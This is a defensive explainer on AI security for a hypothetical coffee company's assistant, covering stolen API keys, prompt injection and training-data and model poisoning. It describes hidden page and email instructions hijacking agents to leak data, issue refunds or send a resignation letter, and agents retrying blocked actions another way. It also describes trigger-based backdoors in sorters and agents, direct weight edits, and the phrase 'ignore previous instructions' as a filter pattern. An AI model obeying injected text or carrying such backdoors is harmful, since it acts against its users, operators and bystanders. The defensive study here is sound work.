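A stolen key has to be revoked at the provider. Menow's *Des accès à l'IA volés puis revendus* points out that replacing a key in a program's settings doesn't disable the old one. A developer at the coffee company could install a new key, see the assistant working again and believe the theft was over, while the thief kept using the old key.

Deleting the stolen key may not be enough either. On AWS, temporary credentials like those in CrowdStrike's case can keep working after someone deletes the key that created them, so the owner also has to block the identity and remove any accounts and keys the intruder added. In June 2026 Blackpanda's client found access keys and service accounts that nobody had requested, along with a virtual machine large enough to stand out in the billing figures. The client's team revoked everything and stopped the machine the same morning, before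 calling in investigators.

Revoking a stolen key interrupts service, which makes people hesitate. At full speed on Anthropic's Scale tier, a thief with the coffee company's key could spend $80 a minute. If the company needs five minutes to install a replacement, leaving the old key active until then costs up to $400, while deleting it first interrupts support for five minutes. Either choice is reasonable. For a company losing $2,000 a minute to a thief, deleting first makes sense. A practice run would show how long the change takes and whether anyone still knows which programs use the key.

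### What providers can see

A provider can look for stolen keys by comparing accounts. If a reseller spreads its traffic over 500 keys, each victim sees at most one unfamiliar internet address and a slightly larger bill, but Anthropic or Amazon may see the same address using 500 unrelated companies' keys. Wiz saw this on a small scale when one home internet address tried several organisations' keys in a single query.

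One address can lawfully use hundreds of keys, because a hosting platform or coding tool may send requests with keys that its customers have given it. Identifying the software at that address doesn't establish whether the keys are stolen either. Willison (2026) describes one-api and new-api, the two programs behind most of the resale relays in an investigation he links to, as legitimate products that can distribute requests across many keys. Unit 42 connected very large numbers of malicious requests to domains running new-api, but it was investigating thefts it already knew about. A provider would have to combine the address with other evidence, such as keys that start sending requests from a new place soon after a leak.

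Providers can also look for leaked keys. In early 2026 Google said it had measures to detect leaked keys and block their use with its Gemini models, according to Tech Newsday's *Researchers identify thousands of live Google API keys with Gemini access*. These measures did not prevent the theft from the Brazilian tire shop in June. Google Cloud also lets customers name separate contacts for security, billing and operations, as IT Brief New Zealand notes. Naming them is worth the few minutes it takes, because a warning sent to a developer who has left the company won't stop a theft.

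A provider doesn't know its customers' plans, so if the coffee company's spending jumped from $77 to $6,700 in a day, Anthropic couldn't tell from the total whether a thief had the key or the company had launched a new product. Blocking a real launch would harm a paying customer, so providers have a reason to wait for stronger evidence. The company can remove that doubt by setting a spending limit in advance.

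## Prompt injection: how it works, whom it harms and how it is detected

A spending limit won't stop an attacker who hijacks the coffee company's assistant to get a refund, because the attack barely changes the company's AI bill. Defenders have to check what the model reads and what the agent then does.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The model receives the company's instructions and any web page or email as one text. The markers between them are only labels, so nothing forces the model to treat a web page as mere information. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), traces the problem to this missing boundary. He thinks the usual comparison with SQL injection misleads developers.

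Database software can keep instructions separate from data. In a parameterised query, the programmer sends the command and the visitor's input separately, and the database never runs the input as a command. An LLM predicts the next token from all the text so far, so it has no built-in distinction between data and instructions.

AI developers have tried to teach models to distinguish instructions from data. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) describes several methods. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart. Instruction Hierarchy trains the model to give the developer's and user's instructions priority over anything in outside data. StruQ puts instructions and data into separate channels and fine-tunes the model to respect the separation. These methods make a model less likely to follow injected text, but behaviour learned from examples can fail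 on wording unlike those examples, whereas a parameterised query works the same way on any input.

David C therefore calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with extensive privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. The coffee company's assistant can issue refunds, and a stranger who can't issue them can still get text to it by writing to the support address.

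### One sentence on its way through an agent

Suppose a spare-parts shop's website has a line of white text on a white background that tells any AI reading the page to end its answer with a recipe for iced coffee. A customer asks the coffee company whether a gasket from that shop fits her machine.

1. The company's software sends the model the standing instructions, the list of tools and her question. The model returns a request to open the shop's page.
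2. The software downloads the page and strips it to plain text. This removes the colours, so the hidden line now looks like any other.
3. The software adds the page to everything it sent before and calls the model again.
4. The model writes an answer about the gasket, and may add the recipe.
5. The customer reads the answer. If she visits the shop's page to find out where the recipe came from, she sees nothing unusual.

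People do put such lines on websites. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes one that told visiting AI assistants to act like a baby bird. The recipe is harmless only because of what the line asks for. A line that told the assistant to look up an order would reach the model in exactly the same way, and the result would depend on the assistant's permissions:

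| What the assistant can do | What injected text could cause |
|---|---|
| Read public help pages and reply | A wrong or odd answer |
| Also look up any order | Another customer's details in the reply |
| Also open any web address | Those details sent to the attacker's website as part of the address |
| Also issue refunds | Payments the company never meant to make |

If the assistant has only the first two permissions, an attacker has to be the person who receives its reply. Once it can also open any web address, the attacker can be anyone whose text it reads, and the customer who asked the question may not notice.

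In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Copilot could read an employee's files as well as email from outside the company. Instructions in an outside email could make it place confidential text in a web address, which the employee's browser then loaded without a click. Pavan Reddy and Aditya Sanjay Gujral, who analysed the case, called it the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production LLM system. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no customer who had been attacked, so EchoLeak is good evidence that a widely used product was open to this attack, but not that anyone lost data.

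Prompt injection can do damage for longer when an agent keeps notes between sessions. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, explains that a document the agent reads during a routine web search can corrupt its long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. The company would then have to clear the agent's memory as well as remove the document. Chu surveyed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tests for attacks of this kind.

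### Who is harmed

The person using the agent can be the victim. Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, and its agent can click and type in the user's own browser session. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company found in its own testing. An email in the user's inbox contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. A user could probably convince the chief executive that the letter was a mistake, but OpenAI's other examples include forwarding tax documents and sending money.

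The operator, the company that runs the agent, can lose money and has to answer for what the agent does in its name. People who never use the agent can also be harmed. The coffee company's assistant, for example, can look up the address of anyone who has ordered from the company. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for a recruiter's AI system to approve it. The recruiter gets a worse shortlist, and a better applicant loses an interview without finding out why.

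A spending cap limits what an account holder loses to a thief, but the loss from a prompt injection depends on what the agent is permitted to do and hardly shows on the bill. The customer whose address leaks doesn't even have an account with the model provider. The closest equivalent to a spending cap would be a limit on how many orders the assistant can look up or how much it can refund.

### What people have put on the web

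Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They reviewed the matches and removed tutorials, news articles and other harmless text. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about eight affected pages per million. Searching two other services, which index servers connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387.

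Most of these injections are attempts by website owners to resist bots that copy their content. Site operators wrote about 81 percent of those in Common Crawl, while comments and other user posts accounted for under 2 percent. More than half of the full set are meant to disrupt the AI's work, usually by making it return nonsense such as random numbers. About 4,100 contain objections to the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, and 3,100 are meant to make bots reveal themselves. Some 1,500 promote a product, a source or a person, including 48 that recommend a job candidate. Only 13 are meant to extract secrets. An instruction to return random numbers may be aimed at a scraper, but it could also spoil the answer an AI gives the coffee company's customer.

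About 87 percent of these instructions were invisible to people, either because browsers don't display the part of the web server's response that contains them or because the page hides them, for example with tiny or pale text. They also tend to stay on pages for a long time. When Khodayari and colleagues checked copies of the pages from a year earlier, two-thirds already contained an injection.

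The team tested 100 of the instructions by having 13 models summarise the pages they came from. Each page came in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs, and the models followed the injected instruction in 81 of them, or 1.6 percent. The rate was highest, at 8 percent, for small models reading plain text. Across all models, it was 3.9 percent for plain text and 1.1 percent for HTML, the page's source code, probably because HTML indicates which lines are hidden.

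These rates include cases where a model failed on the longer formats because the input was too big for it, which counts as not following the instruction but isn't resistance. Stripping a page to plain text removes comments and HTTP headers (information a server sends along with the page), where many injections sit. Some of the 100 instructions probably never reached the models in that format, so the rate among those that did may be higher than 3.9 percent.

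Google published a similar scan in April 2026, using several editions of Common Crawl. It searched for known phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether each match was out of place, and had people check the results. The scan found pranks, helpful notes for AI summaries, advertising, attempts to keep bots away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. One page sent AI readers to another that never finished loading. Malicious cases rose 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the counts, so the rise could be a small number of pages. Google described the attacks as unsophisticated, and many of them as experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

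The security company Forcepoint found more worrying examples. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, one page contained complete instructions for a PayPal payment, written for agents that can make payments. Forcepoint thinks templates shared across several websites are a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse, with 54 templates accounting for 95 percent of cases, but they saw no proof of coordination. Copying can explain much of the reuse. One of their templates appears on 1,463 pages that belong to two hosts. Another appears on 1,018 hosts with about one page each, which looks like a single owner or shared server software. Counts of pages or hosts are therefore a poor measure of how many people are trying this.

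Both scans miss a lot. Common Crawl contains little from social media and nothing from private mailboxes, and a website can show an injection to AI agents and hide it from other visitors. A phrase search also misses unfamiliar wording and text inside images.

### What happens when an attacker tries harder

Laboratories test their models with attacks designed to succeed, often against agents with tools. The success rates they report vary widely by setting and are zero in some. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* covers Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, and an earlier VentureBeat article covers Opus 4.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's figures from August.

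| Model and date of the report | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding agent in a constrained setting, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Agent using a graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | The same agent, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
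| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Browser agent, each attempt | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Direct attacks by the user | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Instructions in emails, web pages, files and tool results | 3.77% |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the attacks, tools and ways of counting differ. They do show how much the setting matters. Opus 4.6 resisted every attempt in the coding test but gave way in most cases when the attacker had 200 tries at a graphical interface. If each try had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, eight would have been enough to reach 79 percent. It took 200, which suggests that some scenarios were easy to attack and others very hard.

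A bigger model isn't necessarily safer either. In OpenAI's indirect tests, GPT-5.6 Luna, at 2.94 percent, did slightly better than Sol.

More recent reports suggest gradual improvement. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external prompt injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) covers Opus 5.5, the model behind the coffee company's assistant. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the report when tested without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in its products.

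The web scans and the laboratory tests describe different dangers, as a rough calculation shows. The closed models in the study by Khodayari and colleagues followed an injected instruction in 5 of 800 runs, or about 0.6 percent. At that rate, if eight pages per million contain an injected instruction, an assistant that opens 2,000 ordinary pages a day would follow one about once in 27 years. An attacker targeting the coffee company can email the assistant instead of waiting for it to open a page, and would need about 200 emails on average for one success at the 0.5 percent rate for Opus 4.8 with safeguards.

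Neither figure is a forecast, because the study tested only summaries and the laboratory's attackers may be better than those the coffee company faces. But the calculation suggests that a page the assistant opens at random is much less dangerous than the support mailbox, through which anyone can send the assistant text written to target it.

### Detectors that read the text

A simple filter searches for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl this way and flagged 20,350, of which 9,676 led to pages containing a real injection. Almost half of the alerts were therefore correct, a very good result for something so rare. Google, however, found that most of its own matches were harmless, often because the page was an article about prompt injection.

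However, a phrase filter misses any wording its author didn't think of, and David C warns that an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. It is unknown how many injections the study's phrases missed, so its figure of eight pages per million is a minimum.

A classifier, a model trained to judge whether a text contains an injected instruction, can catch injections with unfamiliar wording. Suppose one catches 90 percent of injections and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless pages. If eight of a million web pages contain injections, it finds about seven of them and also flags about 10,000 harmless pages, so only about one alert in 1,400 is real. Most of the injections it finds would be pranks or messages to scrapers.

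The result changes with the share of texts that contain an injection, even with the same detector. The two mailbox rates are assumptions.

| What the detector reads | Affected texts per million | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8 | 7 | 10,000 | 0.07% |
| A mailbox that a few attackers write to | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| A mailbox during a determined attack | 50,000 | 45,000 | 9,500 | 83% |

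A detector that raises too many false alerts to be useful as an alarm can still be a reasonable filter. At 2,000 pages a day, the coffee company would get about 20 false alerts daily and one real alert every ten weeks. Investigating each for five minutes would take a person over an hour and a half a day, and they would soon stop. But if the software dropped each flagged page and the assistant answered without it, about 20 customers a day would get a slightly poorer answer, which the company can tolerate.

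Attackers who adapt are a harder problem. Willison considers a filter that stops 99 percent of attacks effectively worthless, because attackers will look for the 1 percent that get through. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 different attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can also improve their attempts. OpenAI trained a model to attack its Atlas agent and let it first test each attack in a simulator, then revise the attack based on how the agent would respond. The model found some attacks that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

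Published defences have done badly against attackers who adapt to them. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences with attacks tailored to each one and got past most of them, although many of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When a vendor quotes a detection rate, the coffee company should ask whether the attackers in the test knew about the detector and could keep trying.

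Willison's conclusion is too strong for a company that responds to failed attempts. If each email had a 1 percent chance of success and the coffee company blocked a sender after ten flagged emails, the chance of at least one success would fall from 63 percent to under 10 percent. An attacker could switch addresses, but the burst of flagged emails would still be a warning.

Relying on the model itself to detect prompt injection is not enough. In the study by Khodayari and colleagues, the closed models flagged the injection in only 25 percent of runs. In six of the 5,200 runs, a model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

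### Watching what the agent does

Attackers can word an instruction in many ways, but most of the harm occurs only if the agent acts on it, and actions are easier to check than prose. The coffee company's software could raise an alert when the assistant looks up an order that doesn't belong to the customer it is talking to, opens an address on a site it has never used, or issues a refund right after reading an outside page. An honest but unusual request can also trigger any of these alerts, such as a customer asking about a machine her mother ordered.

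Combining checks on text with checks on actions reduces false alerts. Suppose one conversation in 100 ends in a refund. If the company investigated only flagged pages followed by a refund, its 20 false alerts a day would fall to about one every five days. However, it would miss an injection that only changes the answer or leaks an address.

David C recommends logging the model's full input, output and tool calls, and checking the calls that fail. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so their early attempts may fail by requesting an order number that doesn't exist or a tool the assistant lacks. These logs matter more for detecting prompt injection than for detecting stolen access, where billing data alone can reveal the thief.

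Chu points out that the harm can come from a combination of steps that are each allowed. Looking up an order and opening a web page are both normal, and the theft shows only when the two are examined together, with the customer's details in the web address. A rule that examines one call at a time would let both through.

A company also needs to know which of its defences is working, and Han shows why the usual attack success rate isn't enough to determine this. An attack may fail because the model declined to follow the instruction, or because the model tried to follow it but the surrounding software blocked the attempt. For example, two agents might each face 1,000 attacks and let ten through, a success rate of 1 percent. The first agent's model refuses the other 990, while the second's refuses 600 and the software blocks 390 attempts. A single careless change to the second agent's permissions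 could raise its rate to 40 percent. Han distinguishes these cases by recording the traffic between the agent's software and the model.

Han's tests covered 15 combinations of agent software and model. In some runs, after the software blocked an action, the model kept trying to achieve the same result another way. Blocking one command is therefore less effective than blocking the result it would produce. The coffee company should refuse all refunds above a certain amount, whichever tool is used to request them.

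### Limiting what injected text can reach

David C advises developers to focus mostly on ordinary software rules that restrict what the system can do, since these don't depend on how the model interprets a sentence. He cites a principle from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges.

The coffee company can apply this literally. When the assistant reads an email from a customer, it may look up only that customer's orders, because the customer could see them anyway. A spare-parts shop has no right to look up orders or request refunds, so once the assistant has opened the shop's page, the software switches those tools off for the rest of the conversation. The assistant can still say whether the gasket fits. The drawback is that a customer who then wants a refund would have to start a new conversation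 or wait for a person.

Safeguards outside the model can greatly reduce losses without making the model harder to fool. If an attacker sends 1,000 emails, each asking for a $600 refund on a machine, and five (0.5 percent) succeed, the company loses $3,000. With a $50 limit on refunds that no employee has approved, it loses $250. If the software also checks that the sender bought the machine and has returned it, the attacker gains almost nothing.

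Approval by a person helps only if the person reads the request. OpenAI advises Atlas users to check each confirmation carefully, to leave the agent logged out of sites it doesn't need, and to give it narrow tasks instead of telling it to take whatever action their emails require. An employee who approves 50 refunds a day may stop looking closely, so the approval screen should show the order and the reason for the refund.

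Cleaning the input also takes little effort. About 87 percent of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were invisible to people, so software that passes on only what a visitor would see removes most of them. Labelling the remaining text helps too: Han found that models recognised malicious content markedly more often when the agent's software attached a note of where the content came from and how far to trust it. Neither step stops an instruction written in the visible text of an email, and cleaning web pages does not protect an agent whose model access runs through a relay that alters tool calls.

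### Whether the flaw can be removed

The NCSC and the companies that build the models mostly agree that prompt injection will remain a problem. David C of the NCSC thinks it may never be completely prevented the way SQL injection can be. OpenAI compares it to scams aimed at people and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

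Some researchers still claim guarantees. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, proposed a design that limits what a fooled model can do, without making the model harder to fool. One model receives only the user's request and writes out the steps needed to fulfil it. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts particular pieces of information. Ordinary software then carries out the steps, tracks where each piece of information came from, and blocks any attempt to send it somewhere the rules don't allow.

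For the question about the gasket, the steps would be to open the shop's page, extract the part number, compare it with the list for the customer's machine and reply. These steps are fixed before the system reads any web page. The hidden line could corrupt the part number, but it couldn't add a refund to the steps, however it was worded, and no filter offers a similar guarantee.

The design does not fully solve prompt injection. It protects the choice of actions but not the accuracy of the information, so the customer may still get a wrong part number and order the wrong gasket. Somebody has to write the rules about where data may go, and a mistake in them makes the system vulnerable again. The design also suits some tasks much better than others. If a customer forwards a technician's report and asks the company to do whatever it recommends, the steps depend on the untrusted text, so the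 software can't set them in advance.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about what kind of agent people want. OpenAI sells an agent that works through a user's inbox and browser on open-ended requests, and says the nature of prompt injection makes firm guarantees difficult, which is believable for such a product. The coffee company's assistant does a few predictable jobs, most of which fit a fixed list of steps. David C is pessimistic about the model, but in his advice on secure design he cites the work by Debenedetti and colleagues and a later paper by some of the same researchers that matches different designs to different tasks.

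He also expects many developers to ignore the advice for a while. SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on unprotected databases. He fears a similar wave of breaches if companies add LLMs to most of their software before they think about prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may not be a good use for an LLM. The coffee company, for example, could move refunds to an ordinary web form and let the assistant use any website to answer questions about gaskets.

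## Poisoned data and models: how they work, whom they harm and how they are detected

Deleting a hostile email protects the coffee company's assistant, but it doesn't fix a sorter that was already trained on it. Someone has to notice the problem before the company can replace the sorter.

### How training ties a trigger to a behaviour

Fine-tuning software gives the model an example, compares the model's output with the answer attached to the example, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that answer more likely. It repeats this thousands or millions of times. Pre-training, the first and largest stage, works the same way, except that the answer is the next token of the text. The software has no way to check whether an answer is honest. If every ticket with a certain odd phrase carries the label "refunds", the adjustments add up until the phrase alone makes the ticket-sorting model answer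 "refunds", even when the message is about a broken pump.

The phrase is then the trigger. The attacker wants the sorter to handle all other messages just as well as before, because the company would soon replace a sorter that got worse at everyday work.

Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because they measure only how well the model does its everyday work. If the coffee company tests its sorter on 5,000 old messages and none contains the trigger phrase, a poisoned sorter and a clean one should get about the same score. Scores can even rise after training on poisoned data. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an agent on records of tasks in a simulated shop, some of them poisoned. The share of test tasks it completed rose from 23 to 44 percent, but it also sent users' personal details to an outside server every time the trigger appeared.

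### Where the poison gets in

*Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) maps the supply chain of LLMs, from the text developers collect to the ratings users give. An attacker can plant a backdoor at four main points along it, but does not have full control at any of them.

| Entry point | Who can put something there | What the attacker can't control |
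|---|---|---|
| Web text for pre-training | Anyone with a website, or an account on a site that accepts edits | Whether the developer collects the page and keeps it |
| Fine-tuning data | People who write, sell or label examples, and customers whose messages become examples | Usually the labels, unless the attacker supplies those too |
| Feedback data | Users who rate a model's answers | How the developer uses the ratings |
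| A downloaded model | Its publisher, or someone who takes over the publisher's account | Who downloads it, and for what |

Web text is the most open of these sources to poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27 percent of a typical pre-training collection. Feedback data can also be poisoned. In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr showed that poisoned ratings can plant a backdoor in a model.

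The coffee company's tickets are an in-between case because a stranger can write to the support address but can't choose the label. The stranger could send genuine refund requests that all contain the same phrase, and the staff would label them correctly. But the rest of each request already predicts the label, so the phrase would probably gain less influence than it would from mislabelled tickets.

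An attacker who can change a model's files can plant a backdoor without any training data. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, a method for editing the weights directly. The researchers changed fewer than ten rarely active neurons (small components of the model). The edited model passed normal safety tests, but after a certain date it made an agent download and run an attacker's code with the agent's permissions. Someone who broke into a company's storage or development systems could do this to a model the company had built itself.

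### Malicious code and planted pages

Two other attacks look like model poisoning but need different remedies. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a model consists of weights and the code that runs them. An attacker can put ordinary malware in the files that runs when the model is loaded, whatever anyone later types. A malware scanner is the right defence against this, but it would pass poisoned weights because they contain no malicious program.

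The boundary is less clear for agents that write and run code. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can lead to an attacker's code running on the victim's machine. In that case the files contain no malware, but the model can produce a harmful command when the trigger appears.

A planted page that a system only retrieves can also be mistaken for poisoning. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. Despite the title, the chatbots probably found the page through web search, since developers don't retrain and release their models overnight. Deleting the page would probably have ended the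 problem within days. But if a developer had already collected it for pre-training, the false ranking could have reappeared in a later model.

### How many documents an attacker needs

Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share, for example 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used.

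The team, from Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (individual weights) from scratch. The bigger models got proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then random gibberish. The team trained 72 models in total, including repeats and some runs with more or less clean text.

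The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, but not with 100. The researchers measured success by how much more unpredictable the model's text became after the trigger. They treated a rise of 50 on their scale as noticeable damage, and the successful attacks ended above 200. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens, compared with 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's.

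Souly and colleagues then resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered, while their share, which was varied from 0.1 to 5 percent, made little difference. Further training on clean text alone slowly weakened the backdoor. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how often the attack worked. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service.

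This doesn't show that 250 web pages could plant a backdoor in today's ChatGPT or Claude. The largest model trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, and producing gibberish is easy to learn. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to make a model write flawed code or drop its safeguards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

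Attackers probably find it harder to get documents into the training data than to produce enough of them. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. The coffee company's data is much easier for strangers to reach, because anyone can send an email that ends up in its tickets. If the finding carries over to the company's sorter, fine-tuning on 100,000 tickets instead of 10,000 would not make the sorter safer.

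### Clean data can strengthen the poison

Adding clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told one copy of the model Qwen3-8B to use only German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the second copy gave German answers to 72 percent of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

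This works partly because a model can pass a trait to a copy of itself through data that seems unrelated to the trait. But Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in cases where that could not be the cause.

| Poisoned data | Trigger | Behaviour after the trigger | Poison alone | With clean data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | The name Michael | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
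| Outdated bird names | The name Michael | Writes like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that game a test | An instruction to pass the test at any cost | Gives harmful or hostile answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Mislabelled images of digits | A white patch | Reads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the third experiment, the model trained only on poison gave harmful answers at about the same rate as the untrained model, so the poison alone had no visible effect.

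The proposed explanation is a small regression model. Suppose the strength of the behaviour depends on two weights, *a* for the task (writing number lists, say) and *b* for the trigger, and that the task is three times as prominent in the input as the trigger. Every poisoned example contains both, so training only has to satisfy 3*a* + *b* = 1, which many pairs of values do. Training commonly penalises large weights, which favours the pair with the smallest sum of squares, *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1. A later question that mentions Michael but has nothing to do with number lists therefore produces the behaviour at a strength of only 0.1.

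Clean examples of the same task show neither the trigger nor the behaviour, so they add the condition 3*a* = 0. Now *a* must be 0 and *b* must be 1, and the same question scores 1. The clean examples have ruled out the task as the cause, so the whole effect is attributed to the trigger. These figures are only an illustration, and Clarke and colleagues offer the regression as a possible explanation, not a proof, of what happens inside a large model.

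The result fits with the one from Souly and colleagues better than it seems to. Their fine-tuning sets always included one refused harmful request for every poisoned example, so the model already had similar examples to contrast with the poisoned ones. Clean data makes the biggest difference when such examples are missing.

Removing the trigger from the number lists eliminated the effect, and neither too few poisoned examples nor unrelated clean data produced it. The experiments used small models, but they suggest that testing purchased data on its own can miss a backdoor. If the coffee company bought a set of labelled messages and fine-tuned a spare sorter on that set alone, the spare might look fine, and the backdoor might appear only after the company mixed the purchase with its own tickets.

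### Poisoned agents

A backdoor in an agent can affect its actions as well as its text. Boisvert and colleagues tested three routes to such a backdoor, on agents that either handled requests in the simulated shop or browsed websites.

The direct method was to add poisoned records to the fine-tuning data. Among about 4,000 clean shop records, 40 poisoned ones had no effect, 80 made the attack work 1 percent of the time, and 100 made it work 97 percent of the time. In the web agent's training set of 45,000 steps, the attack needed 225 poisoned steps to have any effect, and 454 made it work 99 percent of the time. The rise is so abrupt that a developer who tested for poison with slightly fewer poisoned examples would find nothing. Larger models were no safer, since the attack worked almost every time on a version with 32 billion parameters.

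Another route was to publish a model that already had a backdoor and let developers fine-tune it on clean data. After up to 5,000 clean examples, the backdoor still worked over 90 percent of the time in the shop and every time on the web. A quarter to half of these models' earlier training data was poisoned, so a lightly poisoned model might recover more easily. Rewarding the agent only for completed tasks did not remove a lighter backdoor either. Task completion rose from 35 to 45 percent, but the attack's success rate stayed above 99 percent because leaking the details did not stop the agent from finishing the task.

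The third route begins as a prompt injection. Developers often train a cheaper model on records of a stronger one using websites or tools. Boisvert and colleagues planted instructions in the pages and tool results that the stronger model read. When it followed them, the bad action went into the training data. Training raised the rate at which the cheaper model followed the same planted instructions from 17 to 100 percent in the shop and from 41 to 92 percent on the web. If the coffee company trained a cheaper assistant on records of its present one, a single successful hostile page could have a lasting effect, provided enough copies of the incident got into the records.

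### Who is harmed

The victims are the developers who build on the model, the companies that run their software, and those companies' customers. The attacker may never have heard of most of them. Chu puts attacks that sit in the weights or training data in the slowest class because they wait for a trigger. A model poisoned this year could first cause harm two years from now, at a company that didn't exist when the attacker published it.

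Victims of a poisoned model get no unusual bill or error message to alert them. A thief using the coffee company's key would raise its token count, but a poisoned sorter uses as many tokens as a clean one. If someone uses the trigger to get broken-pump complaints filed as refunds, the company pays out a little more than it should. Its best chance of noticing is an employee wondering why those customers got refunds.

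The attacker doesn't have to supply the trigger each time. Anthropic suggests that someone could embed a trigger in web pages to make models unusable whenever they retrieve those pages. The customer who asked about a gasket would get gibberish and blame the coffee company. A relay that resells access may swap in another model without telling buyers, so they can't know which model's history to check.

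Poisoning also harms honest developers. A developer that discovers a backdoor in its base model has to retrain, warn its users and hope that they replace their copies. Huang and colleagues note that developers also split, merge and convert models, so a backdoor may turn up in a model whose name doesn't show which model it came from.

### Records and filters

The cheapest defence is to record where each model and dataset came from. For a downloaded model, the record should include the publisher, the version and a cryptographic fingerprint of the files, which changes if anyone alters them. In its advice on Lazarus, Microsoft recommends comparing every model with its declared original before use and after each update, Help Net Security reports. Legitimate fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, whereas an implanted neuron shows up as a large change to a few.

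Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) adds that capable AI agents can spot such edits when asked to audit a model. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam, who objects that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false positive rates or costs, and that catching experimental edits doesn't prove the method would catch an attacker who designs around it. He is right about the missing figures. Comparing a model with its original is better supported, but it requires a trustworthy original and can't reveal poison that was there from the start.

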